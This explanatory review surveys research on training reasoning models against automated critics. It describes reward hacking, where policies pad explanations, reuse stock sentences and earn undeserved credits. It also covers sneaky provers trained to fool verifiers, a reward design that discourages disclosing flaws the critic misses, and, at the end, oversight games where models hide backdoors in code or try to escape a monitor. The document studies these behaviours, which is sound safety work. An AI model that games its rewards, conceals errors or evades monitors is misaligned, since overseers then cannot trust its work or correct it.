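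They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted solution were correct. Detecting errors therefore requires another source of information about correctness. In the digit task, they used the true verdicts on a random quarter of accepted answers to correct the updates, and accuracy reached 95.2%.

### An exact measure of the damage

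Final answers are weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning, and a second model that judges the reasoning may have its own blind spots. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by choosing a task for which a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly.

In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy must explain a decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true score penalises leaving out relevant features and citing irrelevant ones.

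With the true score as the reward, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The researchers then used a flawed critic that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Since citing every feature is always enough, the policy learned to pad its explanations. One later explanation cited eight features when three were enough. The critic's average score for the policy ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

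Other flaws had different effects. A critic that checked only whether the policy reported the right decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so it provided no signal in 137 of 150 updates, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. A critic that used an outdated set of rules did almost no harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. A language model acting as the critic was also nearly harmless, with a final score of 0.865.

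Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each critic preferred the worse of two explanations, which they call its selection error. After training, they found that the damage, meaning the shortfall from training on the true score, roughly followed

damage = β × selection error × share of updates that carried a signal.

The constant β was 1.81 for critics that overrated explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them. An overrating critic can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while an underrating critic mostly wastes good examples.

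The researchers fitted this formula after the runs, and its constants didn't hold when they repeated the experiment with different software. The padding critic caused 0.218 points of damage in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repetitions. Overrating critics were still more harmful. So a test before training may indicate which critics are dangerous, but not how much damage to expect.

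### Stronger policies against the same critic

The experiments so far mostly change the critic or the reward. To learn whether a capability gap between the policy and the critic makes results worse, researchers have to keep the critic fixed and vary the policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early comparison of this kind. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as ground truth in place of human ratings, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The reward models scored whole responses to general instructions, not individual reasoning steps.

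As training went on, the true score rose and then fell. It followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constants α and β depend on the critic. The true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger critics had a lower β, so the policy could move further before the true score began to fall.

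The size of the policy made less difference. With a 12-million-parameter critic, a 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But the true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between the critic's score and the true score was nearly the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter critic. Gao and colleagues caution that they tested only two policy sizes and that their models were too weak to manipulate the critic deliberately, so their formulas may not hold for models that can.

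In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and diabetes treatment, and in an Atari game. The agents maximised nine flawed, handwritten reward formulas rather than scores from a learned critic. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents ended with a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

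In one traffic simulation, agents were meant to shorten journeys but were rewarded for high average speed. Those with small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway, while those with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the main traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

Whether true reward fell seems to have depended on the type of flaw in the formula. It fell in one of the four cases where the formula gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and in four of the five where the formula measured something different or covered only part of the system. There are too few cases to be confident, but the pattern fits Arunkumar and colleagues' finding that the harm a critic does depends on how it goes wrong.

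The largest comparison with language models as policies is by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 policies to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a critic decided which criteria on a list the answer met. The weaker critic was GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different developers judged the same answers, but their judgments were not used in training.

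Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three outside judges rejected the critic's credit. With GPT-4o-mini and medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% for the 7-billion-parameter policy. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies still earned higher scores from the outside judges.

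With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. This critic was used only with the 7-billion-parameter policy, so it is unclear whether a stronger policy would have exploited it more.

The share of undeserved credits could have risen without the critic becoming easier to fool. Suppose the policy earns 61 deserved credits and 39 undeserved ones early in training. If it later runs out of easy improvements and earns only 21 deserved credits but still 39 undeserved ones, the undeserved share rises from 39% to 65%. The share depends on how many deserved credits the policy earns from recent changes, as well as on the critic's miss rate.

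Other evidence suggests that the policy did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When trained with GPT-OSS-120B instead, it kept nearly all of its gain.

The outside judges aren't a perfect standard either. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as each of the three judges. Its share of rejected credits may be low partly because it makes the same mistakes as the judges.

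They also found a warning sign that doesn't depend on better judges. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the judges' highest score. The wording of the criteria provides information about correctness that the critic's verdicts do not, so the result is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that accepted errors can't be detected from the training record.

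Two smaller comparisons point in opposite directions on whether stronger policies suffer more damage. Training on the product of step scores, which was so damaging for Agrawal, Liu and Huang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hardly affected their 7-billion-parameter one. The larger policy scored 61.0% on MATH-500, compared with 61.7% after training on final answers. Agrawal and colleagues don't list scores for the untrained models, so the larger policy may have resisted the critic's errors or may have changed little during training. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the reverse with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The padding critic did almost no damage (0.017) when the policy started with a true score of 0.672, but clear damage (0.087) when it started at 0.764. A higher starting score made no such difference for their Qwen policy.

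| Study | What the policy tried to satisfy | Policies compared | Effect of a stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned scores for whole responses | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Smaller gain, same overoptimisation |
| Pan and colleagues | Hand-written formulas | Networks differing in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | Lower true reward in five of nine cases |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on criteria | 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | Same rise in undeserved credits, higher scores from outside judges |
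| Agrawal, Liu and Huang | Step scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Much less damage |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | A program that ignored padding | Phi-3.5-mini from two starting points | Damage appeared with the better start |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Gao and colleagues compared the critic's score with the true score, Pan and colleagues tracked only the true score, and Mahmoud and colleagues looked at recent changes. A stronger policy can do better on one measure but not on another. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the largest policy gave the best answers even though its share of undeserved credits rose as fast as the smallest policy's.

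The difficulty of the exploit probably matters more. Stopping the car on the slip road took a capable agent, so only the larger networks learned to do it. Mentioning a topic without making the required claim is easy, and even the smallest of Mahmoud and colleagues' policies could do it. Writing a stock sentence takes no skill. A policy that can't earn a high score by solving the problem has the most to gain from stock sentences, which may be why PRM scores harmed the weakest policies most.

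This suggests that a more capable policy has access to more exploits but is also more likely to earn the reward through correct work. The second effect protects the policy only while correct work scores at least as well as the exploit. With Arunkumar and colleagues' padding critic, correct work sometimes scored worse, because a precise explanation could lose marks for leaving out a relevant feature and a padded one could not.

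Evidence from lists of criteria may not carry over to reasoning steps. Each criterion counts separately, so one undeserved credit doesn't affect the others, whereas a single false step can invalidate a whole derivation. The incentives for length also differ. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' lists was on things an answer should contain, and the medical answers became four times as long during training with GPT-4o-mini. Critics that look for wrong steps reward writing less, and under minimum-based scoring the solutions shrank to nothing.

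In both settings, better checking alone didn't fix the reward. When the outside judges saw the criteria, they preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 86% of questions. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained one on 78%, mainly because the trained policy's answers were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when a policy overtakes its critic. Pan and colleagues' formulas and Arunkumar and colleagues' program cannot solve problems, so there is no capability gap to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare their largest policy's medical knowledge with GPT-4o-mini's. Gao and colleagues' 12-million-parameter critic was far smaller than either policy. Their 3-billion-parameter critic was between the two policies in size, which makes it the closest to a test of overtaking,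 though a model's size is only a rough guide to how well it can judge.

In the clearest case of a policy overtaking its critic, Setlur and colleagues' policies kept improving, but they also received a reward for correct final answers. Most of the failures in this section came from runs without that reward, so rewarding correct answers may matter more than whether the policy outperforms its critic.

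### Whether the surviving errors become concentrated

Training can reduce a policy's errors to a single kind. Tiwari and colleagues' second policy ended up failing in only one way, by using the same sentence for every problem. Arunkumar and colleagues' policy learned to pad but otherwise changed little, and its explanations did not become longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues found no such concentration when they sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the critic credited something that the answer implied or left incomplete, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. These shares hardly changed during training or between subjects. They were nearly the same for both critics, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

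The categories may be too broad to detect concentration. One language model described each failure without mentioning its subject, and another sorted the descriptions, so the shares could have stayed the same even if the policy had come to rely on one phrase or one kind of medical claim. The researchers also counted only the errors that the critics missed. Calculating the blind-spot share would also require knowing how often each critic caught errors of each kind.

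The exploits may explain the difference. A stock sentence or a habit of citing every feature works on any problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. A list of criteria changes with each question, so the policy has to satisfy it with different content each time. Mathematical proofs probably fall in between, since their content varies but steps such as "the other cases are similar" can appear in almost any of them.

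## Training the critic alongside the policy

A fixed critic has the same weaknesses throughout training, which gives the policy time to learn to exploit them. Co-training updates the critic as the policy changes, so an exploit can stop working once the critic learns to reject it. But the critic can learn from an error it missed only if another source labels it as an error. How well the critic keeps up with the policy therefore depends largely on where its new labels come from.

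### Labels from known answers

The simplest source is an answer key. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a critic of the same size. The critic reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, then scores the solution as a whole. At each training step the critic learns from a new pair of solutions:

1. A program compares the policy's latest answers with the key and picks a correct solution.
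2. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong.
3. The critic learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

When the program accepts an answer, that answer is right 96% of the time, but it accepts only 63% of right answers because it can't parse many formats. Hong and colleagues therefore used the program to choose training examples and the critic to score answers.

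With a fixed critic, the reward rose to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 and ended at 29.7%. With a critic trained alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

The updated critic's accuracy on ordinary solutions barely changed from 89.7% on a separate answer-checking test, but co-training made it much harder to exploit. One likely reason is that both solutions in each pair start from the policy's current writing, so the critic can't tell them apart by style.

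This is good evidence that updating the critic can prevent reward hacking, but the setting is easy. Using the program's verdict directly as the reward gave an average accuracy of 57.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for co-training, so the critic added little beyond the answer key. The labels also don't show whether individual steps are correct, so if the policy reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the critic learns to score that solution highly.

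### A critic a thousand times smaller

An earlier OpenAI experiment suggests that known answers can keep a critic useful even when it is far weaker than its policy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They call the policy a prover and the critic a verifier.

The prompt assigns the policy one of two roles, helpful prover or sneaky prover. Both earn reward for solutions that the critic scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. Each round starts by training a fresh critic on solutions from the original policy and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are incorrect according to the answer key. The provers then train against this critic until the sneaky solutions score as well as the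 helpful ones.

To test the critics, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against them. Critics from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When the critic had about a hundredth of the policy's pretraining compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept working until round 4.

Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the critic had a ten-thousandth of the policy's compute. When the two had equal compute, the critic stopped becoming more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict a critic's mistakes more easily when the two are alike, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. A large capability gap did not stop the critic from improving in this experiment, but grade-school problems are easy to check, and such a small critic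 might be unable to follow an olympiad proof.

The sneaky prover's errors became more localised as training went on. GPT-4 rated the average part of a wrong solution as increasingly valid but still rated the worst part very low. An improving critic can therefore confine the remaining errors to fewer steps, where a quick reading is more likely to miss them.

Changes in the policy also helped the critic. Because the helpful prover gets a higher reward for convincing solutions, it learns to write in a way that a small critic can follow. People who had 45 seconds per solution also judged its later solutions faster and more accurately. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a policy trained only for correct answers, so a policy may have to give up some problem-solving ability to remain checkable.

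Later critics were also not consistently harder to fool when the reward prioritized a prover's assigned role over convincing the critic. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, which let the critic tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

### Planted errors

An answer key can't show which step is wrong. One solution is to deliberately make a correct step wrong, so that the location of the error is known.

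*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. A generator rewrites a correct step to introduce an error, and a critic judges the result. To confirm that the new step is wrong, a third model tries several times to finish the solution from each version. The pair counts only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. If the critic accepts the rewritten step, the generator receives +1 and the critic −1. If the critic rejects it, the rewards are reversed. The generator also learns to avoid rewrites that don't ruin the solution.

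After two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on correct and wrong steps from ProcessBench had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. When Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger policy, had to rewrite each step that the critic rejected, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0%.

The results were less encouraging on DeltaBench, which includes long solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because the critic accepted more of the correct steps. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% before the game to 52.8% afterwards. Training against a 7-billion-parameter generator made the critic more lenient towards the errors of stronger reasoners.

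The generator and critic also need to be well matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and further training with this mismatch cut the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues fixed this by pairing the first-round generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a generator and a critic. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the critic accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The critic receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the critic's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier generators so that the critic doesn't forget old errors.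 In a problem about dice, the planted errors progressed from miscounting the odd faces to averaging probabilities without weighting them.

Juneja and colleagues report that when the critic guided four larger policies, it beat the best earlier PRM by an average of 3.4 points, but the scores they list for each benchmark give a simple average gain of only 2.3. They also report that the critic's advantage over prompting methods grows with the size of the policy, but some of their averages don't match the listed scores. Recalculated from those scores, the gain over the earlier PRM is between 1.8 and 2.9 points for each policy, with no steady trend.

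The critic also worked as a training reward for Gemma-3-12B, a larger and newer model than the critic. Gemma reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% when trained with the earlier PRM and 80.0% with a reward based on final answers. This is encouraging for supervision across a capability gap, though accuracy measures only the answers, not the soundness of the steps.

Juneja and colleagues also argue that their game converges to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their argument relies on penalties that give each player a single best response to the other. In general, this doesn't guarantee convergence when the players' rewards are not exact opposites. Even an equilibrium would show only that the critic copes with this generator, because the policy it later supervises never takes part in the game.

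### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A generator's ability limits which mistakes it can plant. Juneja and colleagues found that their critic often missed theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate, and the critic accepted the step. They suspect that their generator was too weak to plant such errors. If so, a stronger policy will make most of its errors with methods whose misuse never appeared in the critic's training.

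The tests that confirm planted errors narrow the range of training errors further. Chen and colleagues' game excludes any error that still lets the model reach the right answer, so the critic is not trained on flawed reasoning that happens to succeed. Juneja and colleagues use a program that compares each step with a reference solution, including wording, numbers and the order of operations. A valid step from a different method could fail this comparison, which might teach the critic to reject sound methods that the reference doesn't use.

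Using the strong policy as the generator would solve part of this problem, since it can use the advanced methods. But it can deliberately plant only errors that it recognizes, and it often doesn't recognize its own mistakes. If the policy and the critic both wrongly treat a theorem as applying to every series, neither will deliberately plant that error.

### Rewarding critiques that help the policy

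A critic can also learn from whether its advice works. In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), policies carry out multi-step tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or running simulated science experiments. The policy makes an attempt, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each of them. If the score goes from s to s′, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

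ln((1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)).

The critic receives a reward of 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15. This rewards the critic for finding the small flaws that remain once the policy is good.

To see whether the policy's failures changed during training, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe failed attempts from the early, middle and late stages. The most common kinds of failure shifted in all four sets of tasks, although the stages overlapped more in the household and science tasks. They then compared an updated critic with a frozen one, using Qwen3-4B as the policy:

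| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Searching for answers | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On two of the four sets of tasks, the policy did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to outdated feedback. However, a critic frozen from the beginning never learns the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the problem is outdated training or missing training. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the two.

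A critique also has to suit the policy that receives it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for writing tasks and research reports, which have no answer key. The critic learned from scores given by GPT-OSS-120B, which read the first draft, the critique and the revision, then judged whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect improved.

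The policy, Qwen3-8B, started at 72.33 on a writing benchmark. Training on revisions guided by the small critic raised its score to 75.96, slightly above the 75.41 it reached with GPT-OSS-120B as an untrained critic. Critics trained alongside other policies helped less, raising the score to 75.08 (trained with Qwen3-4B) and 74.62 (trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model). So a smaller critic can give more useful feedback than a larger one if it has learned what its policy can act on.

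Updating both models in turn over three rounds raised the score further, to 76.72. People comparing the outputs preferred this version on 36 of 49 prompts and the earlier one on 5. Some of the improvement may have come from training the policy in three stages on fresh revisions, because the version with a static critic was trained in one stage. Kim and colleagues did not test three stages with a static critic.

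Rewarding improvement avoids the need for step labels, but it still requires a way to measure the improvement. Li and colleagues used scores from the simulated tasks, and Kim and colleagues used a judge much larger than either model. If that judge can't detect a flaw, the critic gets no reward for pointing it out. The reward also undervalues some critiques that matter for step-level supervision. For example, a critique that identifies a false step in a proof should lead a person to reject the proof, but it doesn't produce a better revision if the policy can't repair the step.

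### How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels new proofs

DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, learns to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language without answer keys or a larger judge. One model eventually learns both to write proofs and to check them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a repeated cycle in which the developers train the critic, start the policy from the critic's weights, and train the policy against the critic. The next critic starts from a model that combines the skills of both. This keeps the capability gap small, but it also makes the two models likely to share blind spots.

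The first critic learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). It lists the problems it finds and then gives a score. If the mathematician's score is s and the critic's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s − s′|, as long as the critic follows the required format.

A critic can earn this reward by giving the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the first critic's reports. It checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied the ratings in training and in this test, so part of the increase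 may come from the critic learning to write reports that this meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no more accurate.

The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is

0.76 × (critic's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − critic's score|) × (rating of the self-assessment).

With a full rating for the self-assessment, the reward works out as follows:

| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
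|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If the critic finds a fatal flaw, the policy earns a higher reward by disclosing it. But if the policy has detected a fatal flaw that the critic missed, disclosing it lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.76. The reward therefore discourages the policy from disclosing flaws that the critic can't find.

As the policy improved, the critic needed labels for new and harder proofs. Experts at first reviewed problems that repeated runs of the critic had reported. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

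1. The critic checks each proof n times.
2. Whenever a check reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses the report m times, and the report stands if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. The process looks at the checks that gave the lowest score. If at least k of their reports stand, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no check finds a valid problem, the proof receives the label 1, meaning correct.
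5. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues don't give the values of n, m and k.

In this process, unlike in a majority vote, a few confirmed reports of an error can outweigh many checks that found nothing. A majority vote makes a critic worse at catching errors that most of its checks miss. Confirming a reported error is also easier than finding one, so the critic can learn to reliably find errors that it now finds only occasionally.

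### When no check finds a flaw

The weak point is the rule that a proof is correct if no check finds a valid problem. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the critic checks each flawed proof 64 times, and each check has the same independent chance q of finding the flaw. (Shao and colleagues used 64 checks when searching for proofs, but may have used a different number for labelling.) The chance that at least one check finds the flaw is

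1 − (1 − q)<sup>64</sup>.

Suppose also that the meta-verifier never makes a mistake and that k is 3, so a proof with only one or two valid reports gets no automatic label. The rounded results are:

| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Chance that at least one of 64 does | Label "correct" | No automatic label | Label "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 4% | 34% | 63% |
| 1% | 47% | 53% | 45% | 3% |
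| 0.1% | 6% | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the critic never detects a certain type of flaw, every proof with that flaw becomes a training example of a correct proof. The same happens to most proofs with flaws that the critic rarely detects.

The critic is then trained on these labels, so when a flawed proof is labeled 1 (correct), a check that finds the real flaw and scores the proof 0 earns no reward. In this calculation, if the critic finds a flaw more than about 2.4% of the time, proofs with that flaw are labeled flawed more often than correct, and training tends to make the critic better at finding it. Below 2.4%, training tends to teach the critic to overlook flaws it used to notice occasionally. Running ten times as many checks would lower this threshold to about 0.24%, but more checks don't help with flaws the critic never finds.

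Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They give no figures, and overall agreement could be high even if the process mislabelled every proof whose flaws the critic never finds. Suppose that of 1,000 new proofs, 800 are correct, 150 have a flaw that each check by the critic finds 5% of the time, and 50 have a flaw that it never finds. If the critic raises no false alarms, the process labels about 950 of the proofs and gets 94% of those labels right. But it labels all 50 proofs in the last group as correct, and they account for 90% of its wrong labels.

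A more informative test would have experts examine proofs labeled "correct", without seeing the critic's reports. The proofs should come from the latest policy and the hardest problems, where undetected flaws are most likely. Shao and colleagues don't report agreement separately for such proofs, or how often the meta-verifier dismisses a real flaw. Such dismissals would add to the false labels.

The finished model's results are somewhat reassuring. For each competition problem, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to 20 of 24 problems from three competitions. These included 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Every solved problem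 had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

A search this intensive could have found false proofs that fool the critic, so the result is evidence against large, easily exploited blind spots. But even if 20 out of 20 accepted proofs are right, the true error rate among accepted proofs could plausibly be as high as 14%. Shao and colleagues also compared the model's proofs with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because the critic that trained the policy also judged the proofs.

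### How far joint improvement can go

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple theory of two abilities improving together. One model both writes and selects the answers it learns from. Let S be its average uncertainty about the answers it writes and V its average uncertainty about the answers it selects, so lower values are better. The gap G = S − V drives both to improve:

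rate of change of S = −α(kG − b)

rate of change of V = −β(kG − b).

Here α and β set how quickly writing and selection improve, and k and b are constants. If writing improves faster than selection, the gap shrinks exponentially from its initial value G<sub>0</sub> to a limit of b/k. The total improvement in writing is

(G<sub>0</sub> − b/k) / (1 − β/α).

If selection doesn't improve, writing improves by the amount that the gap closes. If selection improves half as fast as writing, the total improvement in writing is twice as large, and if it improves nine-tenths as fast, the total is ten times as large. If selection improved as fast as writing, the gap would never close and the equations would set no limit on improvement. According to this theory, a critic that almost keeps pace allows far more improvement than one that lags moderately.

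Exponential curves closely fitted ten rounds of training on mathematics problems, but such curves fit many processes that improve and then level off. A larger concern is that the theory measures ability by the model's own uncertainty. It would count a model as improving even if the model only became more certain of a wrong answer that it always selects. Accuracy did rise in the experiments, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

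Sun and colleagues also tested replacing some selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On training problems from the MATH dataset, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. It didn't help on easier problems, where DeepSeek-V3 had little advantage. The theory predicts that the timing of the replacements hardly matters, and the differences were mostly small, but Llama reached 53.5% when they came at the start and 51.3% when they came late.

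A different theory, online learning, covers a policy that tailors its errors to the critic. Suppose one of N possible critics is always right. For each solution, the supervisor takes a majority vote among the remaining critics, then learns the correct verdict and removes every critic that was wrong. Each mistaken vote removes at least half of the remaining critics, so the supervisor makes at most log<sub>2</sub> N mistakes, or 19 if there are a million possible critics.

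This limit holds however capable the policy is, even if it studies every past verdict before writing its next solution. Under a stricter rule, the supervisor accepts a solution only if every remaining critic accepts it. The perfect critic always remains, so this rule never accepts a wrong solution. But each wrongly rejected solution may remove only one critic from the list, so the rule can reject up to N − 1 correct solutions.

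These guarantees require knowing whether every solution is correct, including the accepted ones. If the supervisor investigates only rejected solutions, a missed error removes no critic from the list. False labels are worse, because when DeepSeek's process labels a flawed proof correct, the rule would remove a perfect critic for disagreeing.

Real critics also have to generalise from the errors they have seen to new ones. Go offers a limited comparison. Earlier research found that simple strategies could beat superhuman Go programs, especially by building a circular group of stones that the programs misjudged. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of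 the circular attack.

The rules of Go settle who won every game, so inaccurate labels weren't the problem. The programs learned to resist particular attacks but not attacks in general. The comparison is limited because a Go program plays moves instead of judging arguments, and its attackers trained only to beat it, whereas a reasoning policy can also earn reward by being right. Still, the result suggests that accurate labels and repeated updates may not be enough to make a critic robust, and that it should be tested against new attackers trained after its last update.

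### Conditions for keeping pace

A critic has a reasonable chance of keeping pace with a stronger policy under four conditions:

- **The labels must reveal errors that the critic misses.** Answer keys, formal proof checkers and experts can do this. Repeated checks by the same critic do it only for flaws that it sometimes notices, and no source can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument efficiently.
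- **The examples must include the policy's own recent errors.** Planted errors are useful extra practice, but they may leave out the methods that only the stronger policy uses.
- **The critic must be able to learn the check.** It can be much smaller than the policy if the solutions are easy to follow, which may require rewarding the policy for writing them that way.
- **Updates must come before an exploit takes over.** The policy trained with a fixed critic in *Cooper* collapsed around step 120, so an update planned for step 200 would have come too late. The critic should also keep practising on old errors, in case the policy returns to them.

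The experiments don't establish how often these conditions hold together. The critics that resisted exploitation best were trained on labels from answer keys. The one critic that labelled its own proofs shared its weights, and probably many of its blind spots, with the policy. None of the studies tracked the critic's miss rate on independently labelled steps from round to round as a policy overtook it. That measurement would show whether the critic was keeping pace or only agreeing with the policy more often.

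## Relying on step-level supervision when no checker matches the reasoner

In most experiments so far, researchers could determine which solutions were wrong by using an answer key, a program or a panel of experts. On harder problems, a policy may produce reasoning that no available reviewer, human or machine, could have written or can fully check. Any critic used to supervise its steps is then weaker than the policy.

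### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat the supervision of a stronger model by a weaker one as a game. A Guard tries to catch misbehaviour and a Houdini tries to get away with it. The researchers had language models play one another in both roles, then used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard (E<sub>G</sub>) and one as Houdini (E<sub>H</sub>). In the Elo system, which comes from chess,

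Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%. It wins 24% of the time with a 200-point deficit and 1% with an 800-point deficit.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at the game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

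Step checking has similar flat regions. The small models that gained nothing from checking sudoku grids were probably in the lower one. A program that multiplies two factors is in the upper one, since it makes no mistakes that more intelligence could prevent. How much the critic's general ability matters depends on where the task places the critic on this curve.

The main experiments used four games:

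- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion.
- **Debate:** a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers. The judge is the Guard.
- **Backdoor Code:** the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor while a third model narrates.

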